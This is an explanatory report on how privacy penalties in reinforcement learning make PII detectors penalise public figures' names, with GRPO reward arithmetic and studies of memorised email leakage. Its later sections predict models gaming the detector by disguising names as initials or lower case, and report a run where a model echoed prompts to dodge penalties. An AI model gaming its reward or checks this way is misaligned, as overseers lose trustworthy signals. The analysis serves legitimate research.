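# Public figures as false positives when language models are trained with a privacy penalty

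## What does a privacy penalty do, and when is a flagged name a mistake?

Large language models learn from web text that includes real people's names, addresses, phone numbers and medical details. A model can memorise some of this and repeat it when asked. A privacy penalty is one way to discourage that. During training, a program scans each answer for personal data, and the developer's scoring rule deducts points for whatever the program finds. Over many rounds, the model learns to give such answers less often.

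Many harmless, correct answers contain a name or consist only of a name, for example when the question is who wrote a novel, who won an election or who was the defendant in a famous trial. A penalty that treats all names alike takes points off these answers too. Many of the people named are public figures, meaning people with a role in public life, such as politicians, celebrities and the heads of large companies.

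### How the score changes the model

Reinforcement learning is training by scoring. The model generates several answers to the same question, a scoring rule (the reward) gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others in its group. If answer *i* has reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

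Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, so a correct answer can still become less likely if the other answers in its group scored better.

A privacy penalty needs a separate detector to mark stretches of text as personal data, also called personally identifiable information (PII). Presidio, Microsoft's PII toolkit, is a typical example. It returns an entity type, a confidence score, and the start and end positions of the marked text. For the sentence "My name is Bond, James Bond", Microsoft's documentation shows a result of type PERSON, running from character 11 to character 15, with a score of 0.8. The result contains nothing else, so it doesn't record who Bond is or that he is fictional and has no privacy to protect.

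In its simplest form, the penalised reward puts the two components together like this:

R = task score − λ × number of detections

The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each detection. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives "Who was the US president in 1995?" as an example of a question whose answer will not change over time. The right answer is Bill Clinton. In a hypothetical example using this question, an answer containing his name gets a task score of 1.0, any other answer gets 0.1, the detector marks only people's names, and λ is 0.5. Four sampled answers might then be scored as follows.

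| Answer | Task score | Names marked | R | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton. | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.41 |
| Bill Clinton, who had beaten George H. W. Bush in 1992. | 1.0 | 2 | 0.0 | +1.00 | −0.16 |
| A Democrat from Arkansas. | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 | +0.16 |
| Al Gore. | 0.1 | 1 | −0.4 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

Without the penalty, training favours both correct answers. Adding the penalty makes the fuller one less likely and the evasive answer more likely, because the evasive answer names nobody. The bare "Bill Clinton" still ranks highest at this λ, so the penalty hasn't ruined the model's knowledge of history. But it has started to teach the model something the developer never intended, and it would have the same effect if the two names belonged to private citizens.

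Published rewards have this general shape, though they measure leakage in different ways. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to negotiate on a user's behalf with R = U − λL, where U scores progress on the task and λ = 0.5. L measures how much of the user's secrets a second model can reconstruct from the agent's reply, not how many names the reply contains. A judge model scores the reconstruction, giving more weight to more damaging secrets. In *Privacy-R1* (2025), the leak term is the fraction of PII units that reach an outside model, and the penalty grows with the square of that fraction.

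The closest published method to a penalty on names is in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, by Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025). They ran named-entity recognition, software that finds the names of people, places, organisations and products, on a user's text and on the model's rewrite of it, then penalised the share of the original entities that remained. This makes sense for a rewrite meant to hide who wrote the text, but when a user asks a factual question, the name may be the answer they want. No published experiment seems to have trained a question-answering model under a penalty on detected names and then measured the effect on its answers about public figures. The table above is arithmetic about one group of answers, so any claim about a fully trained model has to be inferred from related work.

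### Why developers would want one anyway

Training only on harmless material may not be enough to stop a model from leaking private data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (August 2026), Zhang and Mireshghallah trained three models on general-knowledge questions. Afterwards, the models gave out more email addresses belonging to real people, although the training questions contained no email addresses.

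The questions were the 1,052 public items of FACTS Parametric, a test of factual recall by Cheng and colleagues in which Wikipedia supports every answer. The reward had no privacy term. It was 1.0 for a reply containing the correct string, 0.1 for any other answer, and 0 for an empty reply. The email addresses came from the Enron corpus, a large collection of workplace email that a federal regulator released while investigating the failed US energy company. After removing every address that someone could guess from the name (first.last and similar patterns), Zhang and Mireshghallah took 200 pairs of names and addresses. Before and after training, they gave each model a name and asked for the address. They also asked the models to list any Enron addresses without giving them a name.

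On the first test, recall rose in all three models:

- Qwen3-8B, the smallest at 8 billion parameters, went from 0.005 to 0.050, a gain of 0.045.
- Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion, went from 0.050 to 0.135, a gain of 0.085.
- DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, went from 0.155 to 0.370, a gain of 0.215.

For the largest model, that is a move from 31 of the 200 addresses to 74.

To check whether training had simply made the models more likely to invent addresses, Zhang and Mireshghallah created 100 fictional employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the corpus. Recall of these decoys stayed at zero throughout training. On the open-ended request, 82.0% of the addresses DeepSeek listed were genuine before training and 82.2% after, so it was listing more real addresses at about the same error rate. The models' general ability and compliance also changed little. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice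 test of school and college knowledge, stayed roughly flat, and refusals fell by about five percentage points in the two Qwen models and not at all in DeepSeek. A developer who checked only general ability and refusal rates before a release would have missed the change in address recall.

The evidence is limited to one corpus, one kind of personal data and exact matches, and the people in it are mostly US office workers. The recall figures come from each model's best checkpoint, when extraction peaked, which somewhat overstates the effect. The published curves for decoys and MMLU show only the smallest model, and the MMLU check used just 60 questions. The apparent link with model size rests on three models that also differ in family, design and training data. It does not hold on the open-ended request, where the middle model gained the most (from 5 real addresses to 65, against 50 to 83 for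 the largest). Still, the basic finding appears in all three models on both tests, and it fits with earlier work. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on some people's PII can make other people's PII from earlier training data newly extractable. The later study suggests that this can happen even when the second round of training contains no one's contact details.

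There is also some evidence that a privacy term in the reward reduces leaks of personal details. *PrivMeSA* (2026) trained a medical system, in which a local model consults a remote one, with and without privacy terms. With them, the system sent out a personal detail in 6.6% of episodes, compared with 40.1% when it was rewarded for accuracy alone and 51% at the start of training. The comparison comes from a short run in a single setting, but the gap is large.

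A privacy penalty applied while training on FACTS Parametric might not remedy the Enron effect. That training gives a model little reason to write email addresses, so a detector would find few of them to penalize. It would find many names, because some of the questions have people as answers, such as the one asking who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). In this run, nearly all of the penalty would therefore fall on harmless answers, while the leak appeared under prompts that the training never used. To penalize the leak directly, a developer would have to add prompts that draw out private data. Learning to avoid names might also lead the model to avoid email addresses, but Zhang and Mireshghallah did not test any penalty.

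### What counts as a false positive

Zhang and Mireshghallah describe their training data as containing "no PII of any kind", yet the sample question they print asks for a named person's birthday. They presumably mean that the questions expose nothing anyone would want to hide. That is a reasonable use of the term, but a detector set to look for names and dates of birth would flag the question. Whether that flag is a false positive depends on whether PII means information someone would want to hide or any identifying detail, such as a name or date of birth.

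When detectors are evaluated, a false positive is text that the detector marked as PII but that isn't PII. Microsoft defines a detector's precision as the proportion of the text it marked that is PII. By this standard, marking "Bill Clinton" as PERSON is correct. His name is also personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. The definition makes no exception for public figures, though other provisions allow people to say a good deal about them.

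Here, a false positive is a detection that lowers the reward even though the disclosure was acceptable, whether or not the flagged text is personal data. A detector can therefore correctly label a name as personal data and still produce a false positive, if disclosing the name was acceptable.

Three separate judgements are at work here:

1. Is this a person's name?
2. Is that person public?
3. Is it acceptable to state this fact here?

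A name detector tries to answer only the first question, and it sometimes gets that wrong, as when it mistakes the city of Lincoln for the president. Answering the second requires knowledge about the world and working out which person the sentence means, since many private people share a name with someone famous. The penalty is supposed to depend on the third, but the simple formula uses an answer to the first instead.

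The second judgement does not settle the third, so a list of famous names would not solve everything. Microsoft's toolkit supports such a list, an "allow list" of terms that the detector should never mark. Suppose an answer reveals something from Clinton's confidential medical file, and his name is the only item in it that the detector would have marked. If his name is on the allow list, the answer receives no penalty. A list of famous names also would not cover a user who asks for help with a letter and wants her own name at the bottom. She is not a public figure, but there is nothing wrong with the model writing her name.

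### Contextual integrity

For the third judgement, much of the research on privacy and language models borrows a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, called contextual integrity. It treats privacy, in the summary of *Say Something Else* (2026), as a matter of whether information flows appropriately within a social context, and not as secrecy or as control over one's data. Five elements describe a flow:

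- the sender, who passes the information on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom it concerns;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it travels, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires.

Whether sharing information violates privacy may change with any one of five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the information itself and the terms on which it is shared. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, describe a man called Bob who texts a crisis hotline. If he seems to be a danger to himself or others, the counsellor may share his messages with the emergency services. Otherwise, the counsellor may not share them with anyone. The sender, subject and information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and terms differ.

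In the running example, the sender is a model, the recipient is anyone who asks, the subject is a former president, the type of information is the office he held, and the terms are those of an ordinary question about the public record. Hardly anyone would object to that flow. If the information were his medical file instead, the flow would be objectionable, even though the name would be the same.

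The Enron addresses show why secrecy is a poor test of privacy. Anybody can download the corpus, but the employees used those addresses for work and never agreed to the corpus's release, let alone to a model that recites them to strangers on request. Zhang and Mireshghallah treat the addresses as sensitive for this reason, and Brown and colleagues likewise warn against confusing publicly available data with data that someone meant to make public. A public figure's name therefore needs more than a presence on the web to excuse its disclosure, since that would excuse the Enron leak too. Clinton's name is acceptable in the example because of his office and the question asked.

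Contextual integrity identifies the right questions, but answering them is harder. People disagree about what violates privacy, as *Say Something Else* notes, and the norms shift over time. Brown and colleagues add that the judgement often depends on facts outside the text. A detector's output provides even less information. It gives a type of information and a string that may or may not identify the subject, but not the recipient or the terms on which the information is shared.

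A reward can avoid this problem if the context comes with the training example. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, built about 700 synthetic tasks, each with one list of details that the task requires and another of details that it would be wrong to share. Their reward is the fraction of required items that appear in the answer minus the fraction of restricted items that appear. With a reward like this, a politician's name can be on the required list, so stating it raises the score. The lists have to be written beforehand, though, and in this case another language model, GPT-4, wrote them.

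## Why do detectors flag famous names, and how often?

Most PII detectors find names by named-entity recognition (NER), which Shi and colleagues used in their reward. An NER model learns from text with labelled names. It then identifies names in new text by the form of the words and their place in the sentence, neither of which depends on who the person is. "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Carlton" look alike and fit into the same sentences, so a model that catches one will usually catch the other.

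### How a name becomes a PERSON

Presidio runs a set of "recognizers", each responsible for certain types of PII. Some types have a fixed format. Credit card numbers, for example, have 12 to 19 digits that must satisfy a formula, so a pattern and a little arithmetic will find most of them. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* defines the PERSON type as a full name, which can include first names, middle names or initials, and last names. Names have no fixed format, so Presidio relies on a separate language model to find them. Microsoft's *Customizing the NLP engine in Presidio Analyzer* lists the default as en_core_web_lg, an open-source English model from the software library spaCy.

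Microsoft's *Configuring the NER model* has a convenient example, the sentence "Bill Clinton used to be the president of the United States". The process runs roughly like this:

1. spaCy splits the sentence into tokens, in this case its eleven words.
2. The model labels every token. In a common scheme, one label marks the beginning of a name, another its continuation, and a third everything outside a name. "Bill" gets the first label and "Clinton" the second. The clues are mostly local. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, list capital letters, punctuation, prefixes, suffixes and the neighbouring words.
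3. Presidio joins the labelled tokens and translates the model's label into its own, so PER becomes PERSON.
4. Presidio attaches a confidence score. spaCy models don't generally supply one for each prediction, so Presidio fills in a preset number, 0.6 in this example.

The output marks "Bill Clinton" as a PERSON and "the United States" as a LOCATION. As with James Bond, it doesn't show who the person is, because the model has no label for that. The words about the presidency matter only if they help the model recognise a name.

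Two of Microsoft's suggestions for reducing false positives in Presidio don't separate famous names from private ones. The first is to raise the threshold, the lowest score at which Presidio reports a detection. If every name from spaCy gets the preset score of 0.6, a threshold above 0.6 discards all of those names and a lower one keeps them all. The second is to remove recognizers that a dataset doesn't need, but removing the one for names would stop Presidio from flagging private people as well as presidents. Both suggestions are better suited to text that isn't PII at all, such as a nine-digit number that Presidio mistakes for a driver's licence.

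A better NER model wouldn't help much either. Microsoft's *spaCy/Stanza NLP engine* recommends trying newer, slower models for people, places and organisations. Such a model may mistake fewer cities for people, but if it finds more names, it will also flag more public figures, such as presidents.

Presidio is typical in this respect. Microsoft's cloud service for PII detection defines its Person type simply as "Names of people". *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), a study of sensitive data in tables, found the same limitation in Presidio and Google's Cloud DLP, which both treat any match to a known PII pattern as sensitive. Developers also use these detectors on live systems. NVIDIA offers Presidio to check chatbot inputs and outputs, and its sample configuration lists PERSON as the first type.

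The effect is easy to see in web text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) ran Presidio's name recognition on captions and text inside images from CommonPool, a large web-scraped dataset. The researchers then had to remove clothing brands, fictional characters and dead people from the results by hand. They also searched directly for 48,000 well-known living people and found about 113,000 samples that named a celebrity. Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. The names Presidio found showed a similar pattern.

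### What detectors learn from their training data

spaCy and Presidio learned from news-like text, according to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*. News is full of politicians, athletes and film stars, and an annotator preparing it for NER marks all of them as people. A model that learns from such text gets plenty of practice at marking famous names and none at leaving them alone.

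Models built specifically for PII also flag famous names, but for a different reason. Real private data is hard to collect and harder to publish, so developers often invent it. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) identifies a program called Faker as the usual rule-based tool, and some newer datasets use text written by a language model. If a generator invents a customer called Maria Keller, the annotation marks her name as PII. Neither she nor any of the thousands of other customers in the dataset is a public figure. A model can fit such data by marking every name. To learn that some names should stay, it would need examples in which a name is correctly left unmarked.

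Developers also share a small number of datasets, so a gap in one can affect many detectors. Singh and Narayanan link two popular detectors to such datasets, Piiranha to AI4Privacy and Starpii to BigCode. Users had downloaded Piiranha more than 300,000 times and Starpii more than 580,000 times. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) leaves an AI4Privacy dataset out of its tests because several public detectors had already been trained on it. It uses the SPY benchmark instead, which is also synthetic.

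Newer benchmarks record more about each item, but still not whether the person is public. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,427 records in 25 languages, generated by a language model with names drawn from distributions suited to each place. It labels each item by whether the text really discloses it or only mentions it hypothetically, whether it is complete, partial or masked, and how sensitive it is on a three-level scale. All names get the middle level, so a detector could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still flag every head of state.

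Some benchmarks may even reward detectors for flagging public figures. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten datasets, some of them synthetic PII and others general NER tests, under one set of PII labels. General NER tests label names of all kinds, so any politician in them presumably counts as PII, and a detector that sensibly ignored the name would lose points. Nobody seems to have counted the public figures in these datasets, though, so their effect on detectors is still an inference from how developers build the data.

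### What tests have measured

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information* (Dorn, Nobles and colleagues, 2020). They built a tool called Nightjar to remove identifying details from tweets used in research. It ran two NER programs, spaCy and CoreNLP, and removed any name that either one marked. They tested it on 709 English tweets from February 2018.

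Unusually, they labelled a name as a person to mask only if its owner was not a public figure. This was difficult to decide, especially for local figures such as mayors, so they relied on whether Twitter had verified the person's account as being "of public interest". By this standard, the tweets contained 58 persons to mask. Nightjar found about three-quarters of the labelled names (recall 0.735), but roughly six out of every seven of its person flags were wrong (precision 0.144).

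The published results don't show how many of the wrong flags were on public figures. Dorn and colleagues mostly blame more basic errors, in which Nightjar classified something else as a person or detected a name where there was none. Combining two programs also combines their mistakes. The labels have weaknesses too, since one author did all the labelling and a famous person without a Twitter account has no verification to check. The figure of 0.144 shows how low precision can fall when only private names count as correct, but the NER models are now years out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often a current detector flags a celebrity.

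*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) reports a similar result on a different kind of test, in which annotators decided what needed masking to protect someone's identity. More than half of the items that a general NER model marked did not need masking. Setting Presidio to look for organisations as well raised its recall slightly but lowered its precision considerably.

The closest newer measurement comes from mathematics lessons. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators mark PII in transcripts from two online tutoring companies, where "Riemann" might be a student's surname or part of "Riemann sums". With its default settings, Presidio had recall of 0.824 on one platform and 0.906 on the other, but precision of only 0.153 and 0.299. On 130 dialogues they assembled in which students' names appeared alongside names from the lesson, precision was 0.099 and 0.360.

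These results show a recent version of the same problem, but they don't isolate public figures. The names in a lesson may belong to famous mathematicians or to invented children in a word problem. The scores also cover every type of PII, so some false alarms may not involve names. No newer test seems to report separately how often a detector flags public figures.

Several tests have measured how reliably detectors catch names in general. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio's recall for PERSON was between 0.99 and 1.00, with precision of 0.69. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) tested an NER model that found names in a Japanese corpus with recall of 0.951 and precision of 0.866. Recall was lower in the tweets and the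 tutoring transcripts, where people write or speak informally. These results don't suggest that detectors miss famous names more often than others, and a model that learned from news might catch them more often. A reasonable guess is therefore that detectors flag about 95% of names, public or private, in clean, well-written answers.

A detector that catches names well can still miss more sensitive information. On *REDACT*, Vats and colleagues found that Presidio caught 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive, which include medical and criminal information. Both figures are low partly because the test covers many languages and types of PII that Presidio handles badly. Still, a privacy penalty that uses Presidio could apply when a model names a senator but not when it describes the senator's illness.

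### Why precision on a benchmark can mislead

How many flags are correct also depends on whose names appear in the text. Nobody has published the real proportions, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a model's answers to factual questions contain 1,000 names, 50 of private individuals and 950 of public figures. A flag is correct if it falls on a private individual.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 names belong to private individuals and 950 to public figures. A detector that flags 95% of all names flags about 48 private individuals and about 902 public figures, so only 5% of its flags are correct. A second detector that still flags 95% of the private names but only 10% of the public ones flags about 48 private individuals and 95 public figures, so a third of its flags are correct. The second detector is still wrong twice as often as it is right because there are so many more public names.

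In general,

precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where p is the share of names that belong to private individuals, a is the share of private names that the detector flags, and b is the share of public names that it flags. If the detector can't tell public from private, a and b are equal and cancel out, leaving precision equal to p. Its precision then depends entirely on the text, and finding names more reliably does nothing to improve it. The table applies the formula to three kinds of text, with a fixed at 95%.

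| Private share of the names | Precision if the detector flags 95% of public names | Precision if it flags 10% of public names |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the factual answers above | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 95%, as a synthetic PII benchmark might have | 95% | 99% |

Both detectors do very well on the benchmark in the last row, where their scores differ by only about four percentage points, but on factual answers one is right more than six times as often as the other. A benchmark made up almost entirely of private people can't show whether a detector avoids flagging public figures, because it includes so few of them. A penalty could be wrong 95% of the time even if the developer chose its detector for scoring 95% precision on such a benchmark.

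The tutoring transcripts show a similar effect in real text, with higher precision wherever PII was more common. Based on Zhang and colleagues' counts, about 1.4% of the turns in the main test on the first platform contained PII, and Presidio's precision was 0.153. On the second platform, the share was about 3.0% and precision was 0.299. In the second platform's ambiguous dialogues, the share was about 7.0% and precision rose to 0.360, even though the researchers had picked those dialogues to be harder. This is weak evidence, because there are only four sets of transcripts and the platforms differ in other ways.

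The calculation ignores flags on things that aren't names, which would lower precision further. It also counts every flag on a private individual as correct, although a user's own name at the bottom of her letter is harmless. The 5% share is an assumption, and questions about local news or court cases would involve many more private people than questions about presidents.

Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* advises users to test a detector on their own use case. For a privacy penalty, that means running the detector on a sample of the model's own factual answers and having people sort the flagged names into public and private. The sample should include enough private names to measure how many the detector misses, because a detector that flagged nobody would have no false positives.

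## What does the model learn when every name costs reward?

When a detector flags nearly every name, the model loses reward for naming anyone, whether a president or a private citizen. The model's response depends mostly on the size of λ and on how well it can score without the name. The training rule is simple enough to work out the likely results by hand, and several related studies offer a rough check.

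### One question, four answers

In another sample of four answers to the question about the US president in 1995, two name Bill Clinton and get a task score of 1. One refuses to discuss individuals and gets 0. The last, "A Democrat from Arkansas", gets 0.4 because this grader gives more partial credit for a vague but true answer than the earlier one, which gave it 0.1. The detector flags the two answers that contain the name, and each loses λ. As before, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

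At λ = 0.5, the four rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.35 and their standard deviation is about 0.206, so each answer that names Clinton has an advantage of 0.15 / 0.206, or about +0.73. The table gives the advantages for four values of λ.

| Answer | Task score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Clinton (two answers) | 1.0 | +0.94 | +0.73 | 0 | −0.82 |
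| Vague | 0.4 | −0.47 | +0.24 | +1.41 | +1.63 |
| Refuses | 0 | −1.41 | −1.70 | −1.41 | 0 |

Without a penalty, training discourages the vague answer. At λ = 0.5 it slightly encourages the vague answer, although naming Clinton still scores higher. At λ = 0.8 the two correct answers score exactly the group mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages them and reinforces only the vague answer. At λ = 1.2 training makes the correct answers less likely.

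*Need to Know* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model that rewrites private queries, notes that every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer names Clinton and also gives the correct date of his inauguration, a negative advantage makes the date less likely too. The algorithm does not single out the name as the cause of the low score. The model can learn this link only over many groups, as answers with names keep scoring lower than answers without them.

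### When naming still pays

Training can discourage naming even at values of λ below 0.8, where the table shows a positive advantage for it. At λ = 0.7, naming has an advantage of +0.33, vagueness +1.00 and refusal −1.67, so naming and vagueness both become more common as refusals die out. But naming's advantage is positive only because refusals lower the group's average reward. A later group might contain two answers that name Clinton and two vague ones. The answers that name Clinton would then get a reward of 0.3 and an advantage of −1, while the vague ones would get a reward of 0.4 and an advantage of +1.

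In the long run, then, naming has to beat the best alternative. Suppose that the alternative contains no name and the detector never flags it. Naming earns more on average only if

task score with the name − task score without it > λ × q

where q is the chance that the detector flags an answer containing the name. (If it sometimes flags the alternative as well, q is the difference between the two chances.) In the example the left-hand side is 0.6. A detector that flags every name makes naming a losing choice once λ passes 0.6, and one that flags 95% of names, the rough guess for clean text, moves the limit to 0.63.

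A less sensitive detector raises the limit. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether a research agent's web searches gave away private facts, and it caught 76.3% of the leaks. A detector that flagged public figures' names at that rate would raise the limit to 0.79. So a detector that can't tell public people from private ones does more harm to answers about public people as it gets better at finding names.

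The change at the limit is also abrupt, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two answers that give a name and two vague ones, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.01. With a detector that flags every name, naming gets an advantage of +1 at λ = 0.59 and −1 at λ = 0.61. Developers guard against very small reward differences. *Need to Know* adds a small constant to the standard deviation, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) rounds a classifier's score to two decimal places so that noise doesn't become a training signal. Neither step would have much effect on a reward gap of 0.1.

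Suppose the model no longer always knows the answer, but names the right person with probability c, and that a wrong name scores 0. Naming then has an average task score of c, so it beats the vague answer only if c is greater than 0.4 + λq. With q at 95%, the model has to be right about half the time at λ = 0.1, 69% of the time at λ = 0.3 and 88% of the time at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.7, the vague answer earns more reward even if the model always names the right person.

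The penalty therefore works like a confidence threshold, and it should affect lesser-known public figures first. A model is almost always right about which president was in office in 1995 but much less reliable about who was mayor of a mid-sized city. It might stop naming mayors but keep naming presidents, and a developer who tested it only on famous people would miss the problem. One benefit is that the model would also give fewer wrong names, but a developer who wants that could penalise only wrong answers.

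The grader matters as much as λ. Zhang and Mireshghallah's reward gave a vague answer only 0.1, the same as a wrong one. A correct name therefore gains 0.9, and at λ = 0.5 the model only has to be right about 53% of the time for naming to earn more than a vague answer. Giving vague answers partial credit makes avoiding the name much more rewarding.

### When the penalty cancels out

If every answer in a group contains one flagged name, the penalty has no effect at all. Each reward falls by λ and so does the mean:

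(reward − λ) − (group mean − λ) = reward − group mean

The standard deviation doesn't change either. If three answers are "Bill Clinton" and the fourth is "Al Gore", training pushes the model towards Clinton just as strongly at λ = 5 as at λ = 0.

Harm begins when some answers avoid the name. Because the model samples its answers at random, this can happen even if it nearly always gives the name. If 2% of its answers are vague, a group of four contains at least one vague answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 16 about 28% of the time. A single vague answer can have a large effect. If it has a higher reward than the 15 naming answers in its group, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Vague answers could therefore stay rare for much of the training and then become common quickly.

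Two parts of the standard GRPO objective would slow this down, but neither changes which answer has the higher reward. One limits how far a single update can move the model, and the other penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

The questions most at risk are probably those that people can answer reasonably well with or without names. A useful answer to "Who wrote *Beloved*?" can hardly leave out Toni Morrison, but an explanation of the 1995 US government shutdown can refer to "the president" and "the Speaker of the House" throughout. A model will already write some answers like that, so GRPO can reinforce them from the start of training.

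### One penalty per answer or one per name

Whether the penalty λ applies once per answer or once per name makes no difference in the four-answer example, but it matters a lot for a question such as who has walked on the Moon, where the correct answer has twelve names. At λ = 0.5, a penalty per answer reduces the reward for that answer from 1 to 0.5, while a penalty per name reduces it to −5, below the 0 for a refusal. If the grader instead gives a twelfth of a point for each correct astronaut, each name adds about 0.083 and, with q at 95%, the penalty subtracts 0.475, so the answer with the highest reward names nobody. Naming the astronauts would increase the reward only if λ were below about 0.088.

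A per-name penalty most strongly discourages names that don't raise the task score. For example, two answers to a question about whether gravity bends light could describe the same prediction and 1919 measurement, with only the first crediting Einstein for the prediction and Arthur Eddington's expedition for the measurement. A grader that checks only the physics scores both the same, so any λ above zero gives the second a higher total reward. Over time, this would strip names from histories, biographies, literature reviews and other writing that credits people for their work.

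A penalty per answer affects these texts less, but only if they need at least one name anyway. Names after the first add nothing to the penalty, so an answer about Einstein can also mention Eddington. The answer about gravity doesn't need any names, and dropping both avoids the penalty λ. A penalty per answer is also a weak defence against leaks, because a list of fifty patients is penalized no more than a single name. A developer who worries about bulk leaks has a good reason to penalize each name instead, but this would make answers about history worse.

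*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* applies an extreme version of the per-answer penalty to unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing particular material. Its simplest reward gives an answer 1 if it contains no patterns from a forbidden list and 0 if it contains any, however many. A refusal and a vague answer both get the full reward. A second version, meant to discourage refusals, gives 0.4 to an answer with no forbidden pattern, plus up to 0.6 more if a classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal.

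Under the second reward, a flat refusal gets about 0.4 and a vague answer about 1, but an answer that mentions the target still gets 0. Discouraging refusals therefore makes the model vaguer but no more likely to name the target. That suits unlearning, where the developer wants the model to stop mentioning the target. If a list of all names replaced the forbidden patterns, the model would learn to give helpful answers that avoid naming anyone.

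### What the damage would look like

The arithmetic suggests several kinds of lost helpfulness. They are predictions, and each would show up under somewhat different conditions.

- **Missing attribution** should come first under a penalty per name, because it needs no minimum λ. Answers would stay correct but stop saying who discovered, wrote or decided something.
- **Role descriptions** would replace names wherever the grader accepts them. A model acting as judge might give 0.9 to "the president who took office in 1993", since it identifies Clinton. Naming him then gains only 0.1, and a λ of about 0.11 is enough to make the description pay better. A grader that looks for the exact string "Bill Clinton" would give the description nothing extra and so discourage it.
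- **Vagueness** needs a larger λ, or a model that is unsure of the name. It should appear first for lesser-known people.
- **Refusal** should be rarer than one might expect. In the worked example, refusing never beats the vague answer at any λ. It becomes competitive only if the grader gives vague answers nothing, and then only once λq is greater than the whole task score.
- **Disguised names** are possible because detectors make mistakes. If the detector misses one of the two naming answers at λ = 0.8, that answer gets an advantage of +1.60 and the flagged one gets −0.53. A model could learn from this to write names in lower case, or as initials or nicknames.

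A developer who tracked only refusals would probably miss most of this, because the model would still answer every question. Many of its answers would also be true.

There is some evidence from another task that penalties can make a model cautious in this way. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a training run with separate penalties for repetition, echoing, lack of diversity and other faults. Together, these outweighed the positive reward, which was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model stopped optimizing for the reward and began echoing its prompts, which was the safest option. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The account is informal, and its figures don't quite agree. It gives −0.85 both as the combined penalty that caused the problem and as the maximum after the fix. It recommends, as a rule of thumb, that combined penalties not exceed half of the typical positive reward.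 With a task score of 1 and a per-name penalty of λ = 0.5, an output with two names would already exceed that limit.

Models can produce vague answers on request. *ReLearn* (2025), another unlearning method, creates training examples by asking a language model for relevant replies that avoid details such as names, dates and places. Under a privacy penalty, vagueness would be a side effect, and the developer would have no such instruction to look back at.

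### What privacy training has done to helpfulness

The closest measured results come from Lan and colleagues, whose reward adds points for details the task requires and subtracts points for details it restricts. They trained six models and measured how often each one included every required detail. The rate rose in four models, by between 4.7 and 15.5 percentage points. It fell by 1.5 points in Qwen2.5-3B and by 3.1 in Qwen2.5-14B, but these declines represent only one or two examples in a test set of 73. All six models also became better at leaving out the restricted details.

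Lan and colleagues then tested four of the trained models on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark in which an AI assistant acts on a user's behalf. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, scored by a judge model, no model moved more than 0.13 from its starting point, and three of the four rose slightly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trained other models with the same reward and also found that it reduced leaks.

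So a privacy term doesn't have to make a model less helpful. But this reward never penalizes a name that the task requires, so λ is effectively zero for that name. The results are encouraging for rewards that penalize only unnecessary details, but they provide little evidence about a reward that penalizes every name equally.

### What happens when names disappear from the input

Another way to estimate how much names matter is to remove them from a model's input. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, did this for five models, using 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. Their tool replaced each name or other identifying detail with a numbered label, so London got the same location label throughout a text. They restored the original words before scoring the answers.

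The losses varied widely between benchmarks. On RGB, which tests whether a model can answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models lost between 0.22 and 0.44. No model lost more than 0.10 on any other benchmark. On TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, four of the five models improved. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, from 0.70 to 0.78. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in the questions may trigger false associations that the models memorised.

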